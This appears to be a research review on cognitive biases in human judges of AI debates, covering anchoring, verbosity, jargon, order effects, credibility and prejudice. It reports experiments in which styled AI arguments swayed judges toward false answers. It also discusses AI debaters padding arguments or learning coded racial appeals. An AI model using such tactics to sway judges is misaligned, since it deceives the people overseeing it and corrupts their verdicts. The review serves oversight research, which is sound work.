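Someone who badly wants to be right but can't follow the arguments will also have to use cues. Judges of AI debates are often in this position. Careful reading doesn't guarantee fairness either. Petty and Cacioppo allow that people can think hard but mostly come up with thoughts that favour one side, as students with strong views did in the capital punishment experiments.

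Chaiken (1980) drew a similar distinction in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. She had students read a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Among students who expected to discuss the topic later, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Among those who expected to discuss a different topic, the likable speaker changed opinions more than the unlikable one did, and the number of arguments made no difference.

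Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model gives rules of thumb a larger role alongside careful reading than Petty and Cacioppo's theory does. For instance, a reader who knows that an expert wrote a message may find its arguments better. If so, a cue such as the author's expertise can influence even a judge who reads every word.

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo varied the quality of the arguments, which Chaiken's first experiment had not done. They used a message in favour of making students pass an exam before they could graduate. They told some students that the exam might start the next year and others that it might start in ten years, when it would no longer affect them. The message contained three or nine arguments, either strong or weak. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, students with nothing at stake responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality.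 For students who might face the exam, adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive, but adding weak ones made it less so.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had found a similar pattern when they varied the speaker's expertise instead of the number of arguments. Padding a weak case should therefore help a debater when the judge is inattentive or doesn't understand the subject well, and hurt when the judge can see that the extra arguments are bad.

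The effect of the number of arguments is not entirely reliable. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a later experiment, again compared nine arguments with three, this time of moderate quality, and found no significant overall effect. Petty and Cacioppo's theory suggests that nine should be more persuasive, at least among students who didn't care much about the issue.

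It can also be reasonable to be impressed by length. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn from experience that length implies strength, if the strong messages they have met tended to be longer and more detailed. In Bayesian terms, length then has a likelihood ratio above 1. But this holds only while people with better cases write more. An AI debater can write at any length for either answer, so the judge may be applying a rule that no longer works.

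*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the improvement in language models' reward scores during ordinary training came from longer answers.

### Are there really two routes?

The main critics of these theories deny that cues and arguments work differently. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, treat both as evidence, and think the distinction matters no more than whether a painkiller comes as a caplet or a tablet. Suppose an environmental scientist says that governments should ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and so accepts the conclusion. Another believes that experts are usually right, and accepts it because the speaker is an expert. Both listeners have combined a general belief with a fact about this case.

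On their account, the influence of a piece of information depends on how relevant it seems and how much work it takes to use. In these experiments, the cue is often a single line about the speaker, while the arguments fill a page. When Kruglanski and Thompson instead gave people a long description of the speaker's credentials, the credentials influenced the more involved readers rather than the less involved ones.

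Both accounts imply that an overloaded judge will use whatever information is easiest to use, but they differ on what to do about it. If there is a single route to persuasion, a short, clear argument can reach a judge who has little time, and a long list of credentials can sway a diligent one. Making the relevant evidence easy to use should then help more than telling judges to work harder.

A separate criticism concerns the definition of a strong argument. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people who are told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. This definition makes it hardly surprising that strong messages persuade people who think about them. If a message failed to persuade them, a researcher could conclude that its arguments were not strong.

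This definition raises a further difficulty for judging arguments, because an argument can seem convincing after reflection and still be wrong. The experiments show that attentive and inattentive readers respond to different features of a message, but not that attentive readers reach the truth more often.

### Anchoring

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie ask their readers whether the average law review article in 2012 contained more or less than 11,432,839 words, and then ask how many it contained. The figure is absurd, but thinking about it is likely to raise people's estimates because it acts as an anchor.

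The same researchers tested sitting federal judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). The judges read about an injured plaintiff and said how much compensation they would award. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for falling short of the $75,000 minimum for this kind of case in federal court. The motion had no merit, since the plaintiff had obviously lost more than that, but judges who rejected it were still influenced by the $75,000 figure. The 66 judges who did not see the motion awarded $1.25 million on average, and the 50 who did awarded $882,000, about 29% less, according to an extract in Above the Law, a legal news site.

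In an article for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the researchers offer contrast as one possible explanation. An adult looks small beside an elephant and large beside a cat. Similarly, a sensible estimate can seem too low after someone mentions a huge figure. The researchers later extended the work to more than 600 trial judges in three countries, and reported in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015) that misleading anchors affected both damages and criminal sentences.

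An anchor can influence people's judgments even when they believe it is random. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to determine what sentence a prosecutor would demand for a shoplifter. Participants who rolled a high number sentenced the shoplifter to about eight months, and those who rolled a low number gave about five.

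The same effect can occur in a debate about a cost, a date or a probability. If one debater proposes an extreme figure, the judge may reject it and still settle on an estimate closer to it than the evidence warrants.

### Repetition and fluency

People find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne et al., 2010) combined 51 studies and found that repetition raised ratings of truth by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) found a similar effect without repetition. People were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when they were shown in colours that made them easier to read.

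Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the right answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found this effect with statements such as one calling the pleated skirt worn by Scots a sari.

Most of these experiments used isolated statements that nobody contradicted, and participants often first read them without being asked whether they were true. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh found that when people rated each statement's truth on first reading, repetition did not make false statements more believable, provided that people knew enough to reject them. A judge in a debate is already trying to work out what is true, so repetition may influence them less, but judges often lack the knowledge this protection requires.

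### Jargon

Technical language makes an argument harder to read, so if only fluency mattered, it should backfire, and sometimes it does. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Oppenheimer replaced words in essays with longer ones, and readers judged the writers less intelligent.

Technical content can suggest that someone has a deeper explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant information about the brain. This information made bad explanations more satisfying to ordinary adults and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts, who could see that it explained nothing.

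The two results are compatible because needlessly long words only make a sentence worse, whereas a reference to brain scans looks like additional evidence to someone who can't assess it. A debater with specialist knowledge can add as much of this kind of material as the judge will tolerate.

Jargon can also make people rely more on cues such as a speaker's credentials. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed mock jurors a trial about whether a chemical had caused a plaintiff's illness. When the scientific witness used complex language, jurors found him more persuasive if he had impressive credentials, but his credentials made little difference when his testimony was simpler. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts this for people who want to understand an argument but cannot.

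### Expressed confidence

It is understandable that confident speakers are persuasive, since people are generally surer of things they know. But an overconfident speaker can mislead a judge, who may have no way to tell that the confidence is unwarranted.

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had mock jurors read testimony from one witness who was confident about everything and another who admitted to being unsure about one detail. The jurors at first found the more confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had got that detail wrong, they found the one who had expressed doubt more credible.

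Debate could use this, because an opponent has good reason to look for confident mistakes, while in consultancy the judge has to find them alone. The advantage depends on the judge recognising a mistake once the opponent points it out. This was easy in the experiment because the participants learned the truth.

### Order

Somebody has to speak first, so order can affect verdicts even if both debaters write in exactly the same way. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), Hogarth and Einhorn proposed a formula for how people revise a belief one piece of evidence at a time. For judging whether a claim is true, it is

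new belief = old belief + weight × strength of the evidence

Belief runs from 0 to 1, and strength runs from −1 (strongly against the claim) to 1 (strongly for it). The weight is *β* × (1 − old belief) for supporting evidence and *α* × old belief for opposing evidence, where *β* and *α* are the person's sensitivity to supporting and opposing evidence, respectively. An argument against a claim therefore lowers belief more when belief in the claim is high.

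Take a judge who starts at 0.5 and has *α* = *β* = 1, and suppose each side has one argument with a strength of 0.6. If the supporting argument comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The opposing argument then brings it down to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. The reverse order gives a different result:

| Order | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
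| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Psychologists call it a recency effect when an argument has more influence because it is heard last. A Bayesian judge would not show this effect with two equally strong opposing arguments. Suppose the judge starts with a probability of 0.5 that a claim is true, and a supporting argument raises it to 0.8, which multiplies the odds by 4. An equally strong opposing argument would divide the odds by 4, so the judge would end at 0.5 in either order.

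With *α* = *β* = 1, the gap between the two final beliefs is the product of the two arguments' strengths (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), whatever the judge's initial belief. Two arguments with a strength of 0.3 would leave a gap of only 0.09. Going last therefore helps most when both sides have strong arguments. If both arguments support the claim, order makes no difference. Arguments with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 move this judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order.

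Experiments support much of this. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the formula to auditors, who gather evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece, and found recency effects when the evidence conflicted. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also found recency effects with conflicting evidence, and they were stronger when the pieces differed more in value. The effects persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task.

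Other experiments have found primacy effects, in which early information counts for more. Researchers disagree about when to expect them. In a review, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite the view that people who form a judgement as they go tend towards primacy, while those who judge from memory tend towards recency. Hogarth and Einhorn expect nearly the reverse for short and simple material, with recency when people revise their judgement step by step and primacy when they make a single judgement at the end.

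Timing also affects whether the earlier or later case has the advantage. Miller and Campbell (1959) split the transcript of a damages trial into a case for each side. People who heard the two cases a week apart and gave their opinion straight afterwards favoured the later one. People who heard them back to back and gave their opinion a week later favoured the earlier one.

Designers of debate protocols therefore cannot assume that speaking last is always an advantage, or correct for it by a fixed amount. Asking judges for a probability after every turn, as Michael and colleagues did, might produce a different order effect from asking for a single verdict at the end.

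### Four styles in AI debates

Much of this research used single messages or statements, with no opponent to answer them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested several of the same cues in AI debates.

The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the story had often suspected them. Each side set out some facts, argued its case and then replied to the other. The judges saw the debate but not the story.

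Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a rhetorical style, either anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or verbosity. Each style appeared on the true side and on the false side, in two versions, so there were 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Anchoring here means the pull of the first account a judge hears, whether or not it involves numbers.

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and offered a small bonus for a correct verdict. They excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369. Each person judged one debate. To measure the effect of style, they called the first speaker's side A and fitted the model

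logit P(the judge picks A) = *α* + *βX*

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. *X* is 1 if side A used a style, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. *α* reflects the general appeal of side A, and *β* is the effect of style. The estimates were *α* = 0.448 and *β* = 0.366. Side A therefore has an estimated 69.3% chance of winning when it uses a style and a 52.0% chance when its opponent does. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the side using the style, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Judges chose that side about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if style had no effect.

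Each style seemed to help, but none had a statistically significant effect by itself:

| Style | People | Shift towards the styled side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The experiment had too few people per style to show which styles work or whether some work better than others. The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their advantage may have come from content rather than length.

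The design limits what the pooled result means for debate. Only one side used a style, and Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the plain debate. The opponent therefore never pointed out a fallacy or complained about padding, although exposing such flaws is an opponent's job. The design also doesn't show what happens when both sides use the same style, which matters more once debaters train against a judge.

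Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge each debate in advance, and included a styled debate in the experiment only if the styling moved at least one model towards the styled side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates whose styling had already swayed at least one AI judge, and unscreened arguments in the same styles might have less effect. Training would also select for whatever sways judges, though, and from far more attempts.

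Another doubt is that style appeared to help only side B, which spoke second. Side A won 71% of the plain debates, 67% of those in which it used a style, and 50% of those in which side B used one. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this pattern may well be chance.

Judges also did badly in the plain debates, where they were right about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Style probably has more influence when the arguments leave a judge undecided, so its effect could be smaller in debates that help people find the answer.

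Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. But each story was run in only one order, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap might reflect how misleading each story was. The AI models were no more accurate on the stories with the true side first. On the plain versions, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts for those stories and 8 of 12 for the others. This is some reason to think that order did matter to people, but a proper test would run each story in both orders.

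Few judges recognised how the debate had been slanted. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a styled debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the slanted side, and 11% also identified the style. Those who identified the side had chosen it less often than the others had (48% against 63%). This does not show that noticing a style protects people from it, because Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may simply find the side they rejected more biased. Judges who identified the slanted side were about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%).

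Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, since the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right in 77% of cases, while those who gave other reasons were right in 46%. The gap depended heavily on the story. In one about a stolen necklace, high-heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, and 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who used physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

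### Changing the presentation

Warnings and checklists try to change how judges read. Other remedies change what judges see, and the simplest of these is to show half the judges one side first and half the other, so that any advantage from position doesn't always favour the same answer. In the worked example above, the two orders leave a judge at 0.32 and 0.68, which average 0.50, the Bayesian answer. Each verdict is as distorted as before, so balancing the order helps only when several judges' verdicts are combined.

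Researchers can test an AI judge for order bias by running the same comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading model, compare pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only about 65% of the time. They proposed counting a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. A person who has already read a debate can't judge it afresh, so the same test with people needs a different judge for each order.

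Debaters can also write their turns at the same time, so that neither always gets to reply to the other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this format throughout *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, so their results do not show how much it contributed. The format also does not remove any effect of reading order, because the judge still has to read one side before the other.

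Many debate experiments, including that of Michael and colleagues, limit the length of arguments. Equal limits prevent one side from winning by writing more, but they can hurt the honest side if the truth takes longer to explain than a falsehood. Most of these experiments have not tested the effects of the limits themselves.

A statistical correction for length has better evidence, at least for AI judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) estimated how an AI judge would have ruled if the two answers it compared had been equally long. With this correction, the judge's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking based on human votes, up from 0.94. The correction requires many verdicts, and it brings AI judges closer to people, who may themselves favour longer answers.

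Plain-language rules have been tried mainly in law. Charrow and Charrow (1979), in *Making Legal Language Understandable*, rewrote jury instructions, and people understood the new versions better. In the experiment on scientific testimony, simpler language made mock jurors rely less on the witness's credentials. Neither result shows that plain language leads to more correct verdicts. To test that, researchers could give judges technical and plain versions of the same debates, on questions with known answers. The plain versions would have to keep the details needed to expose a false claim.

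## Trust in the speaker and prejudice against the speaker

A speaker's record can be good evidence, but people judging an argument also react to the speaker's name, accent and skin colour. Experimenters can separate the speaker's influence from the argument's by attributing the same words to different people.

### Source credibility

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles on controversial topics, with a source named at the end of each. For the same text, some students saw a source that most students trusted, and others saw one that few did. For an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, the source was either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

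The students learned about the same amount from both kinds of source. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82% after a distrusted one. But they moved towards a trusted source's position in 23.0% of cases, and towards a distrusted source's in only 6.6%, after subtracting the cases in which they moved away. The name also affected what they thought of the reasoning. This table gives the percentage of cases in which students thought the facts in an article justified its conclusion:

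| Student's opinion beforehand | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the article | 72 | 51 |
| Disagreed or didn't know | 50 | 37 |

Using a distrusted name instead of a trusted one lowered these ratings about as much as a contrary opinion did. The experiment had no version without a name, so it can't show whether trusted sources gained support or distrusted ones lost it.

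The effect on opinions also varied by topic. Oppenheimer changed opinions in 36% of cases and *Pravda* produced no net change, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The later meta-analysis *Source effects in communication and persuasion research* found that the source explained about 9% of the variance on average. That average includes only studies with significant results, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

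### The sleeper effect

Four weeks later, the difference between the sources had disappeared. Net agreement with trusted sources had dropped from 23% to about 12%, and net agreement with distrusted ones had risen from 7% to about 14%. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting the content with its source, so their reason for rejecting it fades while they still remember some of the arguments.

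Later experiments often failed to find the sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of results and found that agreement with the message's position rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations among people who had a reason to distrust the message, and by the same amount among people who had seen no message. The rise was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, when people were able and motivated to think about the arguments and learned the reason for distrust only afterward, presumably because they had taken in the arguments before they had any reason to dismiss them.

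The effect was weaker when people remembered why they had distrusted the message, which suggests that reminders might help. However, Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes five newer experiments in China in which Zhou and colleagues added words such as "Shocking!" to health headlines. These words made people more sceptical at first, but belief recovered after two weeks or more, even among people the experimenters reminded of the original wording. The headlines were true, and a sensational word is a weaker reason for distrust than a record of lying, so reminders may still work when the judge has caught the speaker lying.

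The sleeper effect hardly matters for a judge who gives a verdict immediately. It could matter for someone who judges related debates over several weeks, because they might remember a debater's claim but forget that the debater had a poor record. If judges need to know about a speaker's record, they should probably learn it before the arguments.

### When distrust is justified

Oppenheimer knew more about atomic physics than most people, so students had good reason to take the opinion attributed to him seriously. Distrust of a speaker is an error when it exceeds what the evidence about them supports.

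Suppose speakers from groups A and B all endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Each endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise an undecided judge's probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.8. A prejudiced judge thinks speakers from group B endorse 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. For this judge, an endorsement from group B has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability to 0.6.

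The mistake grows when several people testify. If three people from group B independently support a claim and one person from group A denies it, the odds that the claim is true should be 4³ / 4 = 16, a probability of 0.94. The prejudiced judge gets odds of 1.5³ / 4, or about 0.84, a probability of 0.46, and so sides with the one speaker from group A against three equally reliable people.

Prejudice here means discounting what someone says because they belong to a group, when membership carries no information about their accuracy. A related error is giving too much weight to group membership when it does carry information. Suppose 90% of speakers in group A and 70% in group B are reliable, where reliable speakers are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. A judge who knows nothing else has some reason to trust a speaker from group A more. If a speaker then gets five independently checked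 claims right, the odds that the speaker is reliable are multiplied by (0.9 / 0.5)⁵, or about 19. The probability becomes 99% for someone from group A and 98% for someone from group B. A judge who still treats the two speakers very differently is ignoring their track records, which are now better evidence than their group membership. Bayes' rule does not determine whether it was fair to use the group figures at all.

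### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. Fricker argues that, besides reaching a false verdict, the jury wrongs Robinson as someone capable of knowing things and telling others. She does not count an honest mistake about a speaker, made without prejudice, as testimonial injustice.

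Fricker proposes that hearers notice when prejudice is likely to have affected them and raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility. This is difficult because they must also know how much to raise it. The judge in the example above would have to replace a likelihood ratio of 1.5 with one of 4, but could not get the right figure from the testimony.

She also thinks that giving a speaker too much credibility is not usually an injustice in the same sense. José Medina disagrees in a 2011 article, arguing that credibility is comparative, so excessive trust in some people can depend on too little trust in others. Whether or not he is right about the ethics, credibility is comparative in a two-sided debate, because doubling the odds in favour of one debater's answer has the same effect on the verdict as halving the odds in favour of the other's.

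### Famous and unknown authors

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how reputation affects people who assess arguments professionally. They used a finance paper by two members of the team, Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither. The paper was not online, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it.

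The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection (%) | Recommended acceptance or minor revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4 | 9.9 |
| None | 48.2 | 23.6 |
| Smith | 22.6 | 58.8 |

The odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection were about 6.5 times as high with Smith's name as with Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper better on specific questions, such as whether the data supported its conclusions. As in the experiment with Yale students, the name affected how people judged the reasoning, which was identical in every version.

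Some of this difference might be reasonable, because a distinguished economist's papers are probably better than average. But an editor who knows the author's name can already take this into account, and needs reviewers to provide information that the name does not. Suppose the author's record triples the odds that a paper is good. If two reviewers each include that factor in their assessments and the editor then applies it again, the author's reputation multiplies the odds by 27 instead of 3.

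The experiment used only one paper, and the gap might be smaller for work that is more obviously good or bad. Naming the author in the invitation also affected who agreed to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% agreed when it named Inoua. The people who accepted invitations naming Inoua were more lenient than those who accepted anonymous ones. This offset enough of his disadvantage that the paper no longer did significantly worse under his name than under full anonymity.

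### Accent and dialect

In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) had people listen to trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep". Listeners thought the statements less likely to be true when the speaker had a foreign accent, even though the speakers were only reciting sentences that a native speaker had provided. Lev-Ari and Keysar attributed this to the difficulty of understanding accented speech rather than to prejudice against foreigners. When they told listeners about this difficulty, listeners corrected for a mild accent but not for a heavy one.

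The finding has not held up well. According to *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (2024), Souza and Markman used the same statements with Brazilian and Korean speakers and found no effect of accent. They also found that making speech harder to hear with background noise did not change ratings of truth. Stocker found no effect of accent in Switzerland either.

A follow-up by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) reported that hearing more of an accent makes people trust its speakers more. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust in What Nonnative Speakers Say*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Barlow and colleagues failed to replicate this result. But their listeners understood accented speech as well as native speech, so this was not a good test of whether people believe speech less when it is harder to understand.

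Accents can also affect credibility through prejudice. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* summarises a larger body of research in which listeners rated people with standard accents as more competent in job interviews and more truthful as eyewitnesses. The gap was larger for accents associated with groups that already face prejudice, which the difficulty of understanding an accent would not explain on its own. A listener judging whether ants sleep may have little reason to think about the speaker, but someone assessing a witness has to decide whether to believe them.

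A witness's dialect may have affected how jurors judged her testimony at George Zimmerman's murder trial in Florida in 2013. Rachel Jeantel, who had been on the phone with Trayvon Martin shortly before Zimmerman shot him, testified in African American Vernacular English. *Language and Linguistics on Trial* (Rickford and King, 2016) reports that one juror later said she had found Jeantel hard to understand and not credible. Nobody can know how the jury would have reacted to the same testimony in standard English, but people who misunderstand a witness are in a poor position to judge her.

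### Race in mock trials and hiring

Many experiments have asked mock jurors to judge the same case with defendants of different races. These experiments test prejudice in verdicts more than trust in a speaker, since some of the defendants said nothing. *Racial Bias in Mock Juror Decision-Making* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2005), a meta-analysis of these experiments, found that jurors were slightly harsher towards defendants of another race, by about 0.09 standard deviations for verdicts and 0.19 for sentences. The effect on verdicts is roughly the difference between conviction rates of 50% and 54%. *Do They Matter?* (Devine and Caughlin, 2014), a broader meta-analysis, found that most personal characteristics of jurors and defendants were only weakly linked, on average, to judgements of guilt.

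A small average effect can hide larger effects in some cases. In *White Juror Bias* (2001), Sommers and Ellsworth varied whether a trial drew attention to race. White mock jurors treated Black and white defendants similarly when the trial drew attention to race, but were harsher on Black defendants when it did not. People may correct for prejudice when something reminds them of it. If so, ordinary mock trials could underestimate prejudice, because participants may guess that the experiment is about race.

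Employers in résumé experiments don't know they are being studied. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés, and employers responded to 9.7% of those with typically white names and 6.5% of those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Typically Black names reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points on average, and a fifth of the companies accounted for about half of the lost responses. If people who judge arguments vary as much as these companies do, identifying the most prejudiced people would help more than giving everyone the same training.

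Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers could add a debate to experiments on name bias in hiring. An argument against a candidate because of their name might look plainly racist once written down, and at least some judges would then reject it. Nobody knows which candidate an employer should choose, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't affect the choice. Researchers could therefore swap the names between two résumés, repeat the debate with new judges and see whether the verdict changed.

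One problem is that judges would know they were in an experiment. Another is that a debater could appeal to prejudice without mentioning the name, for instance by saying a candidate wouldn't fit in with the team. Irving and Askell themselves worry that an AI system might learn to use coded racial language because it is persuasive. The opponent would have to recognise the code and explain it to a judge who might not want to hear it.

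### Hiding who is speaking

The most direct remedy is to remove the speaker's name. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, anonymity improved the unknown author's chances and removed the famous author's advantage. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that those whose reviewers could see authors' names had a smaller share of papers by newcomers to the conference. The analysis adjusted for the conferences' size, age and reputation, but conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

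Anonymity can work most of the time, though it is rarely perfect because reviewers can recognise a research topic or a writing style. Le Goues and colleagues (2018) asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess who had written the papers, and between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess.

When anonymity is voluntary, a missing name can also suggest that an author is not well known. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher had begun encouraging authors to remove their names. More prominent authors were less likely to do so. If, for example, 60% of unknown authors and only 20% of famous ones removed their names, a missing name would triple the odds that the author was unknown. Requiring all authors to remove their names avoids this problem.

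Hiding identity can also remove helpful context. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment with French employers who had volunteered to consider résumés without names. Anonymity reduced the share of minority candidates they interviewed. These employers may have been unusually fair-minded, and without the names they could no longer make allowances for things like gaps in employment. The experiment provides little evidence about employers who refused to take part, and they may be the ones whose prejudice anonymity would restrain.

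Courts usually can't hide a defendant, but the organisers of a written debate control everything the judge sees. They could withhold the speakers' identities and still report how many of each speaker's earlier claims had passed checking. That would give the judge evidence of each speaker's reliability without any group label.

### Contact and canvassing

Other remedies try to reduce the prejudice itself. One long-standing idea is that people become less prejudiced when they meet members of another group on equal terms and work towards shared goals. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies and found that people with more contact were generally less prejudiced. But most of these studies did not assign contact at random, so the result may partly reflect less prejudiced people seeking more contact.

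In *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates became friendlier towards Muslims in the league, for example by training with them after the season ended. Their behaviour towards Muslims they didn't know changed much less. A judge will usually be assessing strangers, so this result is discouraging.

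A brief conversation can reduce prejudice. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla studied canvassers in Miami who talked to voters at their doors for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to what transgender people experience. Voters who had this conversation were less prejudiced against transgender people than those who talked about recycling, and the difference lasted at least three months.

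Kalla and Broockman (2020) tried to identify what made such conversations work. In three further experiments, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. Adding an exchange of personal stories, in which the canvasser listened without criticising, reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

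This contrasts with the conversations about conspiracy theories, in which facts and evidence changed people's minds. A debater who shows that a stereotype is false may correct the judge's belief about a group without changing how the judge feels about its members. The effect of canvassing is also small, and the experiments measured attitudes towards a group, not whether people became better at judging what its members said.

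### Implicit-bias training and jury instructions

Implicit bias is a tendency to associate a group with good or bad qualities automatically, whatever one's stated opinions. Psychologists usually measure it by how quickly people can sort words and faces into categories. Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of ways to change such measures and found that many worked, though often weakly. But changes in the measures did not explain changes in behaviour, so there is little reason to expect that lowering a judge's score would make the verdicts fairer.

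The changes also tend to be brief. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine interventions that immediately reduced implicit racial preferences, and none still had an effect several hours to several days later. A judge could take the training just before a debate, but this would help only if implicit preference scores affected verdicts.

Lai and Lisnek (2023) later evaluated a day-long course on implicit bias taken by 3,764 American police officers. A month afterwards, the officers still knew more about the subject than before the course, but their increased concern about bias had faded, and they were using the recommended strategies less than they had intended.

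Paluck and colleagues (2021) were similarly cautious about the whole field in *Prejudice Reduction*, a review of 418 experiments. About three quarters of the experiments tested brief, inexpensive interventions, and few of these measured long-term effects. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Canvassing is among the better-supported methods because its experiments were large and measured effects months later, though the effects were modest.

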